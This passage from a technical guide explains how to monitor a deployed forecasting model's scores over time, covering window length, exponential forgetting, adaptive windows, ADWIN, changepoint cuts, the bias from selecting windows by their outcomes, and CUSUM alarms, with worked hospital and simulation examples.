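The term in the left-hand brackets is the noise. If the daily scores are independent, each with standard deviation σ, the noise has standard deviation σ/√k. The term in the right-hand brackets is the bias, which can't exceed the largest gap between μⱼ and μₜ in the window.

Suppose the expected score moves by at most Δ per day. The oldest day in the window is k − 1 days old, so the bias is at most (k − 1)Δ. With one label a day, the total error is of the order of

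(k − 1)Δ + 1/√k.

This sum is smallest when k is of the order of Δ^(−2/3), and the error is then of the order of Δ^(1/3). If Δ is 0.001, the best window is of the order of 100 days and the error is of the order of 0.1. Because the error scales with the cube root of Δ, the drift has to be one-eighth as fast to halve the error.

The constants depend on the record. The hospital model's daily Brier score has a standard deviation of about 0.19. If its expected value rises by 0.001 every day, the average lags by half the length of the window and has the following errors.

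| Window (days) | Bias | Standard deviation of noise | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| 42 | 0.021 | 0.029 | 0.036 |
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.019 | 0.053 |
| 365 | 0.182 | 0.010 | 0.182 |

The best window is 42 days, but any window from 30 to 60 days comes within 8 percent of the smallest error, so a rough estimate of the drift is enough to choose one. For a classifier with the same drift and a thousand labels a day, the best window would be about five days, and the error would be around 0.003.

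Suppose instead that the expected score jumped once, by δ, K days ago. Adding m days from before the jump gives a bias of δm/(K + m) and lowers the variance from σ²/K to σ²/(K + m). If Kδ² is less than σ²/2, every added day lowers the mean squared error. With 30 days since the change and σ = 0.19, this holds for any jump smaller than about 0.025. *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (Capponi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) credits Pesaran and Timmermann (2007) with showing that the window should be chosen to balance the bias from old data against the variance from using only new data.

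### Fixed windows and exponential forgetting

A fixed window works well if the operator knows roughly how fast the score drifts. Exponential forgetting replaces the window's abrupt cutoff with weights that shrink with age, so a score *a* days old gets a weight of αᵃ, with α slightly below 1. The operator keeps only two running totals, and each day multiplies both by α, then adds the new score to the first and 1 to the second. The first total divided by the second is the faded average. *Dynamic Ensemble Size Adjustment for Memory Constrained Mondrian Forest* (2022) tracks a classifier's accuracy this way with α = 0.995. *Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams* (2022) points out that this method doesn't require saving old measurements, though an operator with a monitoring record already has them.

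Prati and de Faria give the memory horizon as 1/(1 − α), which is 200 cases when α is 0.995. For comparison with a fixed window, (1 + α)/(1 − α) is more useful because it gives the length of the fixed window that has the same noise and the same lag behind a steady drift. With the same α, that length is 399 cases. Matching the hospital's 42-day window requires an α of about 0.953.

Twenty-one days after a jump, days from before the jump make up half of the 42-day window and carry 37 percent of the exponential weight. After 42 days, the fixed window no longer includes them, but they still carry 14 percent of the exponential weight.

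Both methods need a setting chosen in advance. *Online Machine Learning Techniques for Predicting Operator Performance* (2016) argues that tuning it well requires knowing the variance of the errors, which may change as the data drift.

### The adaptive rolling window

Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, choose the window from the scores themselves. Each period may contain one score or many. At time t, their algorithm works as follows:

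1. Compute the average μ̂ₖ for every look-back length k from 1 to t.
2. Compute a noise bound for each average. With nₖ scores in the window and a sample standard deviation of v̂ₖ, the bound is ψ̂(k) = v̂ₖ√(2 ln(2/δ′)/nₖ) + 8M ln(2/δ′)/(3(nₖ − 1)). M is the width of the range of possible scores, and δ′ sets the chance that the bound fails. For a window with a single score, the bound is M.
3. Estimate the bias of each window by comparing it with every shorter one. The estimate φ̂(k) is the largest value of |μ̂ₖ − μ̂ᵢ| − ψ̂(k) − ψ̂(i) over all i ≤ k, or zero if none is positive.
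4. Choose the k with the smallest φ̂(k) + ψ̂(k) and report its average.

Step 3 works because two windows with the same expected score should differ only by noise, which the two bounds cover. A larger difference is evidence that the expected score has changed. The idea comes from the Goldenshluger–Lepski method, which statisticians use to decide how much to smooth a curve.

Suppose a classifier handles 100 cases a day, each score has a standard deviation of 0.2, and the expected score jumped from 0.16 to 0.20 ten days ago. In the table, every average is assumed to equal its expected value, and the settings are δ′ = 0.1 and M = 0, as in Han and colleagues' experiments.

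| Window (days) | Average score | Noise bound | Estimated bias | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.049 | 0 | 0.049 |
| 10 | 0.200 | 0.015 | 0 | 0.015 |
| 26 | 0.175 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.010 |
| 40 | 0.170 | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.015 |
| 100 | 0.164 | 0.005 | 0.016 | 0.021 |

The algorithm chooses 26 days, 16 of them from before the jump. The 26-day average is 0.025 below the ten-day average, which is just within the sum of their noise bounds. The reported score is therefore 0.175, although the true expected score is 0.20.

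### What the guarantee covers

Han and colleagues prove that if δ′ = δ/(3t), then with probability at least 1 − δ,

|reported average − μₜ| ≤ C × minimum over k of [φ(k) + ψ(k)].

Here φ(k) is the largest true gap |μⱼ − μₜ| in the window, ψ(k) is a noise bound that uses the true variance, and C grows only with the logarithms of t and 1/δ. So the error is at most a moderate multiple of the best bound someone could get if they knew exactly how the expected score had moved. The proof assumes bounded scores and independent data.

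After one changepoint, with n scores since the change, the error is at most of the order of σ/√n + 1/n, apart from logarithms, the same order as if the operator had known the date of the change. Under a steady drift with one label per period, the error is of the order of Δ^(1/3), which is the best possible order, and the algorithm achieves it without using the value of Δ. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) proves a similar result for training a model.

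The guarantee describes how the error scales, but it is far too loose to use as a margin of error. For a year of daily Brier scores from a stable hospital model, with δ = 0.1 and M = 1, the explicit version of the bound is about 0.95, nearly the whole range of the Brier score.

Setting M to zero, as in the experiments, makes the noise bounds much smaller, but it also gives any window of identical scores a bound of zero, which is a problem for records with few labels. If a model forecasts 0.2 every day and the last two days had no event, both scores are 0.04, so the algorithm can pick a window of two days or fewer and report 0.04. With one label per period, the algorithm fails even when the scores differ, because a one-period window always has a bound of zero. An operator who sets M to zero should also impose a minimum window length.

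### Experiments on papers and house prices

In their experiments, Han and colleagues test how well the algorithm selects models, not how accurately it estimates a score. They apply it to the difference between two models' scores, keep the model that looks better, and repeat this in a knockout tournament.

One dataset contains 118,883 machine-learning papers submitted to arXiv over 200 weeks. The task was to estimate the share of papers about deep learning each week, and the candidate models were averages over different stretches of the past. Only five papers a week were available for choosing between them. The other contains 211,432 apartment sales in Dubai over 192 months, with ten candidate models for predicting the logarithm of the price. The table gives the mean squared error of the selected models. The arXiv figures exclude the error that no model could avoid.

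| Window for comparing models | arXiv (× 10⁻³) | Dubai |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 2.4 | 0.071 |
| 1 period | 6.7 | 0.071 |
| 4 periods | 4.5 | 0.069 |
| 16 periods | 2.4 | 0.071 |
| 64 periods | 1.7 | 0.091 |
| 256 periods | 1.9 | 0.095 |

The share of deep-learning papers drifted slowly, so long windows did well. Dubai prices changed more abruptly, which favoured short windows. The adaptive method avoided the worst results on both datasets, though it was not the best on either. A fixed window of 16 periods did exactly as well as the adaptive method on both, but nobody could have known beforehand that 16 was a good choice.

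### ADWIN

Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, introduced an older method called ADWIN, which keeps one window and shortens it when the data change. Each new value joins the window. ADWIN then tries every way of splitting the window into an older part with n₁ values and a recent part with n₂. It drops the older part if the two averages differ by at least

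√(ln(1/δ)/(2n₁)) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n₂)),

and repeats the test on what remains. This is the threshold in the version that Komiyama, Fouché and Honda (2021), in *Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits*, analyse; the original differs slightly. It assumes values between 0 and 1.

The crude model's expected Brier score rises from 0.16 to 0.40 after 300 days. With δ = 0.05 and every average at its expected value, ADWIN drops the old days 53 days after the change. Its threshold depends on the range of possible scores, not their actual variance, so rescaling this model's two possible scores, 0.04 and 0.64, to 0 and 1 shortens the delay to 14 days.

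The range is a bigger problem for the log score. Even with forecasts clipped at 0.001, the range is about 6.9, so a modest rise in the average is small by comparison. *AdaptLSTM* (2026), a paper on forecasting cloud workloads, cites ADWIN's assumption that values are bounded as one reason it suits continuous errors poorly.

Komiyama and colleagues call the original analysis incomplete because it treats the window length as fixed, although it depends on the data. They prove new bounds on the error of ADWIN's average. If the mean drifts by at most Δ per step, the average error is of the order of Δ^(1/3), ignoring logarithmic factors, which matches Han and colleagues' rate. With c changepoints in T steps, it is of the order of √(c/T), whatever the size of the jumps. A jump too small for ADWIN to detect adds little error to the average. But the proofs set δ to 1/T³, which makes the test very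 cautious. In the example, with T = 365, the test would need 170 days even with the rescaled scores.

The data ADWIN keeps after a split may still include some from before the change, so the split does not reliably date the change. *Sparse Adaptation for In-Context Learning on Data Streams* (2026) runs ADWIN on a model's errors and, after an alarm, searches backwards for a likely changepoint before deciding which data to keep.

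### Lower thresholds

Cautious thresholds make windows too long, as with the 26-day window. *Adaptive Derivative Estimation via Stein's Unbiased Risk* (2026) describes a related rule that picks the longest window consistent with all shorter ones. One parameter sets how much disagreement is allowed, and raising it gives longer windows with less noise and more bias.

In *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting*, Li, Lyu and Wang (2026) set the tolerance from the data with a bootstrap, which imitates fresh samples by drawing repeatedly from the values in a window. They fit one forecast to a long window and another to a short recent one, then score both on the short window. They reject the long window if its forecast scores worse by more than the 90th percentile of the score gaps that resampling produces.

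When the forecast is simply an average and the score is squared error, the rule rejects the long window if the two averages differ by more than about 1.645σ/√n, where n is the number of values in the short window. In the 100-case example, the rule would choose 13 days instead of 26 and report 0.191. Even when nothing has changed, each comparison has a 10 percent chance of rejecting the long window. The rule makes many comparisons, so it will often pick needlessly short windows in stable periods.

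The tests concern forecasts of value at risk, a high percentile of financial losses. In simulated data whose mean jumped halfway through, the bootstrap rule had a mean squared error of 0.019, against 0.028 for the best fixed window and 0.125 for the whole record. When the mean followed a random walk, a fixed window of 250 periods did slightly better than the rule, with a total excess loss of 4.9 against the rule's 5.4. On daily losses of the S&P 500 share index from 2006 to 2025, where forecasts also covered the average loss beyond the percentile, the rule had the best mean score, 0.0226 against 0.0236 for the best fixed window.

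Capponi and colleagues extend Han and colleagues' method for selecting models. Their theory allows the distribution of inputs to change, which part of the earlier analysis ruled out. They tested the method by predicting returns on US shares, grouped into 17 industries, from 1990 to 2016. It explained 4.9 percent of the variation in returns, 14 percent more than the best fixed window did. In the 1990 recession it explained 2.7 percent, while a model that assumes distinct market regimes did worse than always forecasting zero.

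### When a changepoint cut is better

A cut works better than an adaptive window after a clean, sizeable jump. Suppose the jump in the 100-case example follows 100 stable days. Cutting at the true date reduces the squared error by about 36 times the noise variance, and the standard penalty is 19 times the variance, so PELT would cut close to the true date. The average since the cut would have a standard error of about 0.006, while the adaptive window is off by 0.025.

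A correctly placed cut discards almost nothing useful, because a jump large enough for PELT to detect is far too large to average across. After a long stable period, the gain from a cut is roughly Kδ²/σ², and for records of 200 to 1,000 days it has to exceed a penalty of about 11 to 14. Adding any number of old days helps only when Kδ²/σ² is below one half.

Smaller jumps can go undetected even though they bias the average. In a year of daily hospital scores, PELT could still miss a jump of 0.12 thirty days after it happened. The adaptive window with δ′ = 0.1 and M = 0 would miss jumps of about the same size too.

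Neither method handles slow drift well when labels are scarce. If the hospital's expected score rises by 0.001 a day, PELT typically makes no cut until about 180 days have passed, and by then the average lags the current expected score by 0.09. With the same settings as before and a minimum window of 20 days, the adaptive method settles on a window of about 240 days and lags by 0.12. The 42-day fixed window lags by only 0.02, so an operator with reason to expect slow drift should use a fixed window or exponential forgetting.

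False cuts are harmful if the operator discards the data before them. *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* (2026) tested methods for predicting extreme interference on communication channels. On data with no change, its detector raised about five false alarms per run, and each one made a method that restarts its window lose its whole accumulated sample. Under drift, a method that kept its history and reorganized it after each alarm had 38 to 47 percent lower pinball loss, a proper score for forecasts of a percentile. ADWIN can't recover the data it drops, but Han and colleagues' algorithm and a daily rerun of PELT both reanalyze the full record, so they may later remove a false cut.

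The adaptive window makes most sense when the score keeps changing by irregular amounts and labels are plentiful, because its guarantee doesn't require the score to stay constant between changes. But it can only average over consecutive days up to the present, so it can't include last winter's scores without also including those from the summer in between. Han and colleagues leave seasonal patterns to future work.

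## When the choice of window depends on the outcomes

When an operator splits a record with PELT or picks a look-back window based on the scores, the outcomes affect which cases are averaged. A model tuned to the resulting score may then do better by issuing false probabilities, and the score may be a biased estimate even when every forecast is honest.

### Why outcome weights break a proper score

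Suppose a case counts with weight w₁ if the event happens and w₀ if it doesn't. If the true probability is q, the expected weighted penalty of a forecast p is

q w₁ S(p, 1) + (1 − q) w₀ S(p, 0).

Dividing by q w₁ + (1 − q) w₀, which doesn't depend on p, turns this into S(p, q\*), the ordinary expected score for an event with probability

q\* = q w₁ / (q w₁ + (1 − q) w₀).

Under a strictly proper rule, the best forecast is therefore q\*, which equals q only if the two weights are equal or q is 0 or 1. If q is 0.1 and event days count five times as much as other days, the best forecast is 0.36. If only event days count, the best forecast is 1, no matter how rare the event is.

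Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules*, proved the general result for forecasts of a number. If the outcome has density g and the evaluator multiplies a proper score by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome, the expected score is lowest for the density

f(y) = w(y)g(y) / ∫ w(z)g(z) dz.

Any weight that varies with the outcome therefore makes the score improper, and the formula shows which distorted forecast gets the best expected score. Scoring only the outcomes above a threshold ranks forecasts the same way as giving those outcomes a weight of 1 and the rest a weight of 0.

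### The forecaster's dilemma

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) uses a simulation to measure how selecting cases by their outcomes distorts scores. The simulation draws μ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/3, then draws an outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 2/3. The perfect forecaster knows μ and issues the correct distribution. The unconditional forecaster always issues the long-run distribution, and the "extremist" shifts the perfect forecast up by 2.5. The table gives their scores on all 10,000 outcomes and on the top 5 percent.

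| Forecast | Squared error, all | Squared error, top 5% | CRPS, all | CRPS, top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Unconditional | 0.99 | 4.30 | 0.57 | 1.48 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 | 2.05 | 0.79 |

On the top 5 percent of outcomes, the extremist wins under both scores and under the log score. Those outcomes average about 2.06, but μ averages only 0.69 there because very high outcomes are mostly luck. The perfect forecast is too low by 1.38 on average, while the extremist is too high by 1.12. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma. If people check forecasts only after a catastrophe, forecasters do well by always predicting one. The reversal disappears when μ explains most of the variation in the outcome, so the problem is worst for events that are hard to predict.

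It also appears in real forecasts. Lerch and colleagues compared models of United States inflation from 1985 to 2011. Over the whole period, a model whose parameters could drift had a CRPS of 0.143 for the current quarter, against 0.167 for a simpler model with fixed parameters. In roughly the tenth of quarters with the highest inflation, the simpler model scored better, with 0.214 against 0.236. On those quarters, all four models also seemed, implausibly, to predict inflation better a year ahead than for the current quarter.

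The choice of cases has also contributed to a dispute about weather models. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* compared three AI models with a physics-based one on record-breaking heat, cold and wind in 2022. The physics-based model tended to do best when only observed records were scored. The AI models generally did better under scores that emphasize extremes but also count false alarms. The AI models predicted too few records, so their errors were mostly misses. The physics-based model's errors were mostly false alarms, which don't count when only observed records are scored. *Beyond the record* (2026) proposes checking whether a forecast gives a record a meaningful probability, even if the forecast's average stays within the historical range.

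### Emphasizing extremes without selecting them

For forecasts of a number, an evaluator can put the weight on thresholds instead of outcomes. The threshold-weighted CRPS is

∫ w(z)(F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

Every case still receives an ordinary Brier score at each threshold z, so the total remains proper. When all the weight is on thresholds above 1.64, the perfect forecaster in the simulation scores 0.018 and the extremist scores 0.575.

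With this weighting, if no outcome in a window exceeds the threshold, the forecast that gives extremes the lower probability scores better, even if that probability is too low. Lerch and colleagues found that tests based on weighted scores seldom identified the superior forecast better than tests based on ordinary scores did. However, *Localizing Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, a later working paper, reports that its family of weighted scores gives such tests more power in the region of interest. This kind of weighting can't help the hospital, because a yes-or-no outcome has only one threshold. Its operator therefore has to be careful about which mornings to count.

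### The worst of ten windows

Suppose an event has a probability of 0.1 in each of 1,000 independent cases, and a model forecasts 0.1 every time. Its expected Brier score is 0.09. An operator divides the record into ten windows of 100 cases and investigates the worst one.

A window with k events has an average score of 0.01 + 0.008k, so the worst window is the one with the most events. Each window's average score has a standard deviation of 0.024. The largest of ten normal draws is on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the normal approximation gives the worst of ten windows an expected score of 0.127. The exact binomial calculation gives 0.129, because event counts are skewed towards high values. The best window has an expected score of 0.055, less than half that of the worst, even though the distribution is the same in every window and every forecast probability is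 correct.

A simple 95 percent interval doesn't correct for choosing the worst of the ten windows. The chance that the whole interval lies above the true 0.09 is about 1 percent for a window picked in advance, but nearly 10 percent for the worst one.

Selecting the worst window also makes whatever the operator does next look more effective than it is. If the operator retrains the model after finding that window, the score on the next 100 cases will improve by 0.039 on average even if the retraining did nothing, because the expected score for those cases is 0.09 again.

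This selection bias arises even when forecasts are honest, and it is separate from the incentive to misreport. If a developer tunes the model to do well in its worst window, the best constant forecast is the average event rate in that window, 0.148. That forecast lowers the expected worst-window score by only 0.002, but it overstates the risk by almost half. The selection bias here is about seventeen times larger than the gain from misreporting, so an operator who never trains on windowed scores should worry mainly about selection.

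### When every segment appears in the report

Reporting scores for all the segments removes part of each problem. If the operator averages over all cases with equal weight, the overall score is the same wherever the cuts fall. The outcomes then don't affect the weights, so honest forecasts remain optimal.

An average of segment averages is riskier, because the outcomes can change a case's weight. Suppose a record has no events in its first 199 days, and the true probability of an event on day 200 is 0.1. If an event happens that day, PELT with the standard penalty and no minimum segment length puts the day in its own segment, so its score has weight w₁ = 1/2 in the average. If no event happens, there is only one segment, and the day's score has weight w₀ = 1/200. With these weights, the forecast with the best expected score for day 200 is 0.92. A minimum segment length of 11 days prevents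 the cut in this example, and averaging over cases instead of segments removes the incentive to misstate the probability.

The incentive also returns if a developer tunes the model to one segment from the report, such as the one with the most events, even when the report includes the other segments.

Selection bias cancels in the average over all cases but remains in the separate segment scores. With squared-error costs, 1,000 cases and the standard penalty, PELT makes a cut only where the averages on either side differ by at least √(2 ln 1000) ≈ 3.7 standard errors. An ordinary test of that difference will give a p-value of about 0.0002 or less for every cut, including false ones, so a small p-value after segmentation is no further evidence that a change is real.

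False cuts should be uncommon in a stable record with independent scores, but each one creates a large apparent change in the average score. If PELT wrongly separates the last 100 of the 1,000 cases, their average score must differ from that of the other 900 by at least 0.094, which is more than the true score of 0.09. The report might show 0.081 before the cut and 0.175 after it. The distortion is usually much smaller when there is a large real change, because PELT would have cut near it anyway and only a few cases close to the change can end up on the wrong side.

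### Windows fixed before the outcomes

The cleanest remedy is a predictable window, in which each day is included or excluded before its outcome is known. Choe and Ramdas give each day an indicator ξ, equal to 1 if the day counts and 0 if it doesn't. It can depend on anything known before that day's outcome. Their examples include weekdays and days after a market crash.

The fair-game argument for average scores still holds here because the indicator is known before the day's outcome. The average score over the selected days therefore estimates the mean expected score on those days, and Choe and Ramdas show that their confidence sequences also remain valid.

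For the hospital, "the 30 days after the unit fills" is a predictable window, but "the 30 days in which the unit filled most often" isn't, because nobody can identify those days until they are over. Earlier outcomes may determine when a window starts, as long as they don't count in its average.

Letting the model's own forecasts decide which days count creates a subtler problem. Choe and Ramdas mention a comparison of rain forecasts that used only days when at least one of two forecasts was 0.5 or higher. This is valid for estimating the scores on those days, and Lerch and colleagues likewise consider it safe to group cases by forecast when checking calibration. But if the other forecast is below 0.5, a model tuned to this score could exclude a difficult day by forecasting 0.49 instead of 0.50. Choosing days by the date, the inputs or a fixed reference forecast prevents this.

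A cutoff date can also make a case's inclusion depend on its outcome. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) discuss a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. In a test set of questions resolved by 2025, the answer can only be no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026. They found that at least 3.8 percent of the questions in one dataset, and at least 10 percent in another, were easy to answer for this kind of reason. Hospital records have the same problem. A readmission within 30 days may be recorded on day 3, but its absence is certain only after day 30, so a window that adds labels as they arrive will contain too many readmissions. Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been checked by the evaluation date. For the hospital, this means waiting 30 days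 before scoring any case.

The main drawback of predictable windows is that they align poorly with the changes. If an operator learns in June that something changed in May, a predictable window chosen in response can only start after the discovery. A window chosen from the calendar may include data from both before and after the change.

### Cutting on other data

Retrospective cuts are safer if they are based on data that contain no information about the outcomes being scored. Inputs often meet this condition, although cutting on them misses changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes. But in some systems, outcomes affect later inputs. A full intensive care unit today usually means more beds in use tomorrow morning, so a cut based on tomorrow's bed count depends partly on today's outcome. This problem is avoided if the decision to place a day in a new window uses only the inputs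 available by that morning, but changes are then found later.

Another option is to split the cases in half, find the cuts with one half and compute the scores with the other. In the example with ten windows, an operator could use 50 of the 100 cases in each window to pick the worst window, then score that window on its other 50 cases. The expected score on those 50 cases is 0.09, so the selection bias is gone.

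Splitting the data leaves half for each step. The standard deviation of a window's average rises from 0.024 to 0.034. To find a jump in the event rate from 0.1 to 0.4, PELT needs about 34 cases on each side without the split and roughly twice as many with it. The halves must also be independent. A hospital with one case a day could assign alternate days to each half, but a run of full days would then affect both halves and bring back some of the bias.

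Models being compared should all be scored on the same windows, because a separate search for each model may give one of them an easier set of cases. Using the same windows has no downside, but it doesn't restore propriety. The perfect forecaster and the extremist were scored on the same top 5 percent of outcomes, and the extremist got the better score. Similarly, if two models forecast 0.10 and 0.15 throughout the ten windows, and 0.10 is the true probability, the second model still has the better expected score in the window with the most events.

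### Conditioning on the detection

Some statistical methods use the same data to find a changepoint and to test it. They correct for the search by comparing the observed difference only with differences in datasets that would have led to the same detection.

As a simplified example, suppose the operator reports a cut whenever a difference exceeds 3.72 standard errors, and observes a difference of 3.8. The ordinary p-value is 0.00014. But if nothing has changed, 72 percent of the differences that pass the threshold are at least as large as 3.8, so the corrected p-value is 0.72 and the evidence for a change is negligible. A difference of 5 standard errors would have a corrected p-value of about 0.003.

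Real algorithms compare many possible dates, so the condition is more complicated, but the principle is the same. *Exact Post-Selection Inference for Changepoint Detection and Other Generalized Lasso Problems* (2016) gives an example in which the data have one true changepoint and the algorithm is set to find two. The ordinary test produced a small p-value even at the false one. The paper's corrected test uses a normal distribution truncated to the values that lead to the same detection. When there is no change, its p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be. *Computing Valid p-value for Optimal Changepoint by Selective Inference using Dynamic Programming* (2020) provides such a test for optimal segmentations. The test compares the averages of neighbouring segments without assuming that the true mean is constant inside each one, so it suits a slowly drifting score.

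Valiollahi Mehrizi and Chenouri found that the correction often left the tests with little power and the confidence intervals "undesirably wide", because finding the changepoints had used up most of the information in the data. They propose conditioning only on the changepoint under test, or on that one and the detections most relevant to it. *Testing for a Change in Mean After Changepoint Detection* (2019) also gains power by conditioning on less, dropping details that earlier tests had held fixed for mathematical convenience, such as the direction of each estimated change. *Improving Power by Conditioning on Less in Post-selection Inference for Changepoints* (2023) develops the same strategy further.

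Most of this work concerns changes in the mean. *Post-selection inference for quantifying uncertainty in changes in variance* (Carrington and Fearnhead, 2024) extends it to changes in variance, which is the kind of change the hospital's forecasts undergo when the bed-count feed fails. The exact results generally assume normal noise, but the Brier score of a constant forecast can take only two values. An operator should therefore treat the corrected p-values as approximate, especially for short segments with few events.

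*Post-Selection Inference for Changepoint Detection Algorithms* (2018) notes that such tests can also yield confidence intervals for the difference between segment means. For a segment's own score, a cruder method is to make the intervals wide enough to hold for every possible segment at once. A record of 1,000 cases has 500,500 possible segments, and dividing the 5 percent error rate among them widens the margin from 1.96 to about 5.3 standard errors. For a segment of 100 cases with the correct forecast of 0.1, the margin grows from ±0.047 to about ±0.13, which is larger than the score. The normal approximation is also unreliable so far into the tail. The method is simple and works however the operator found the segment, but it is only useful for long segments.

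### Locating a change after an alarm

The corrected tests above apply to a record of fixed length. If a detector monitors the data as they arrive, the outcomes also determine when the record stops. *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization* (Saha and Ramdas, 2025) presents a method for this situation that produces a set of plausible dates for the change once an alarm goes off. The method can work with any detector that the user can run on simulated data.

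The method tests every date t up to the alarm as a candidate changepoint and keeps the dates it can't reject. If the true change came later than t, the data just after t will look like data from the old regime, and if it came earlier, the data just before t will look like data from the new one. When both distributions are known, the test statistic Mₜ is the largest likelihood ratio against t from any stretch of data that starts at t or ends just before it.

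Saha and Ramdas prove that if t is the true date, Mₜ reaches 2/α with probability at most α. Their set keeps every date for which

Mₜ < 2/(αrₜ),

where rₜ is the probability that the detector would have raised no alarm before t if nothing had changed. The user can estimate rₜ by simulation.

Suppose the event rate jumps from 0.1 to 0.4, α is 0.1, and false alarms are rare enough that rₜ is close to 1. The limit is then about 20. An event is four times as likely in the new regime as in the old, and a day without one is two thirds as likely. If the ten days before t contain four events, the ratio in favour of the new regime is 4⁴ × (2/3)⁶ = 22.5, so t is excluded as too late. If the eight days starting at t contain no events, the ratio in favour of the old regime is 1.5⁸ = 25.6, so t is excluded as too early.

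For finite samples, the set contains the true date with probability at least 1 − α, given that the alarm did not come before the change. Saha and Ramdas prove that this condition is unavoidable for detectors that are certain to give a false alarm eventually. If the alarm comes before the change, no set of dates up to the alarm can contain the true date.

In one simulation, the mean of normal data rose by one standard deviation at observation 500, and the alarm came 13 observations later on average. The 90 percent sets contained about 12 dates and included the true date of the change in 94 percent of the runs without a premature alarm. In a version that finds its limits by simulation, the sets contained about 9 dates and included the true one in 91 percent. When the mean rose by half as much, that version's sets contained about 34 dates. They included the true date in 90 percent of the runs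 without a premature alarm, but in only 55 percent of all runs.

These figures assume that the distributions before and after the change are known. The method also works when the new distribution is unknown, but if the old one is unknown, it requires a further assumption about the detector. The general version assumes independent observations, and hospital outcomes may not be independent.

The set of dates does not provide an interval for the model's average score since the change. Saha and Ramdas warn against calculations like computing an ordinary interval from the scores between the latest plausible date and the alarm, because the data determine both ends of that stretch. They provide valid intervals for the parameters of the old and new distributions by combining an interval for each plausible date. If a model always issues the same forecast, an interval for the new event rate converts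 directly into one for the expected Brier score, which is a linear function of that rate. This conversion is not available for a model whose forecasts vary from case to case.

For such a model, the operator can start a predictable window the day after the alarm and score only new cases. The cases between the change and the alarm help to date the change but don't count towards the new score, so a slow detector delays both the warning and a usable score.

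## Raising alarms on a live stream of scores

A live monitor has to test every day whether the model has got worse, using only the data so far. An ordinary significance test is designed for a single look at the data, so repeating it every day raises the overall chance of a false alarm.

If an operator tests each day's cases separately at the 5 percent level and nothing changes, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40 percent after ten days and 99 percent after 90. Testing all the data collected so far makes this chance grow more slowly but doesn't stop it growing. If the operator repeats a two-sided 5 percent test of a normal mean each time a new observation arrives, the chance of a false alarm is about 37 percent by the 100th observation and keeps rising towards 1. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, note that Anscombe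 called this "sampling to a foregone conclusion" in 1954.

One fix is to split the 5 percent among all future tests, for example by giving the *i*th test a share proportional to 1/i². The 100th test then runs at a level of about 0.0003 percent. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, found that this correction gave much looser bounds than methods designed for continuous monitoring, because it ignores how much data successive tests share.

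### Two guarantees

A monitor can limit false alarms in two ways. The stricter guarantee caps the probability of ever raising one. If the cap is 5 percent, then on average at least 95 of 100 stable models will never trigger a false alarm, however long they run. The weaker guarantee sets a minimum for the average run length, which is the expected time until a false alarm when nothing has changed. Under this guarantee, every stable model may eventually trigger one.

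A detector can have a long average run length and still often raise false alarms early. Saha and Ramdas (2026) note in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* that this risk is bounded for a large class of detectors. If the guaranteed average run length is A observations, the chance of a false alarm in the first m observations is at most m/A. When A is ten years of observations, the chance in the first year is at most 10 percent.

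The weaker guarantee is reasonable when a false alarm takes an hour to check. The stricter one suits alarms that take a model out of service, but it makes late changes slower to detect because the evidence needed to raise an alarm grows over time.

### CUSUM

E. S. Page introduced the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, in 1954. It compares two forecasts of each outcome, an "unchanged" forecast p₀ and a "changed" forecast p₁. With S as the log score, the sum after day t is

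Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + S(p₀, yₜ) − S(p₁, yₜ)),

starting from zero. It rises when the changed forecast scores better, and the monitor raises an alarm when it reaches a threshold.

Suppose the unchanged forecast is 0.1 and the changed one is 0.4. An event adds ln(0.4/0.1) = 1.39, and a day without one subtracts 0.41. The table uses a threshold of ln 100 = 4.61.

| Day | Event? | Change in sum | CUSUM |
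|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | −0.41 | 0 |
| 2 | no | −0.41 | 0 |
| 3 | yes | +1.39 | 1.39 |
| 4 | no | −0.41 | 0.98 |
| 5 | no | −0.41 | 0.58 |
| 6 | yes | +1.39 | 1.96 |
| 7 | yes | +1.39 | 3.35 |
| 8 | no | −0.41 | 2.94 |
| 9 | yes | +1.39 | 4.33 |
| 10 | yes | +1.39 | 5.72 |

The alarm comes on day 10, when the sum is 5.72. This is the changed forecast's total advantage since day 3, the start date that favours it most. CUSUM therefore searches for a single cut as scores arrive, with both forecasts fixed in advance.

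If the event rate is 0.4, the sum rises by 0.31 a day on average and takes about 15 days to reach the threshold. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2023) cites the classical result that when the distributions before and after the change are known, no method with the same average run length has a shorter worst-case average delay.

The result depends on choosing the right two forecasts. If the event rate doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, the sum in this example still falls by 0.05 a day on average, because 0.1 remains the better of the two forecasts. The chart would react mainly to chance runs of events.

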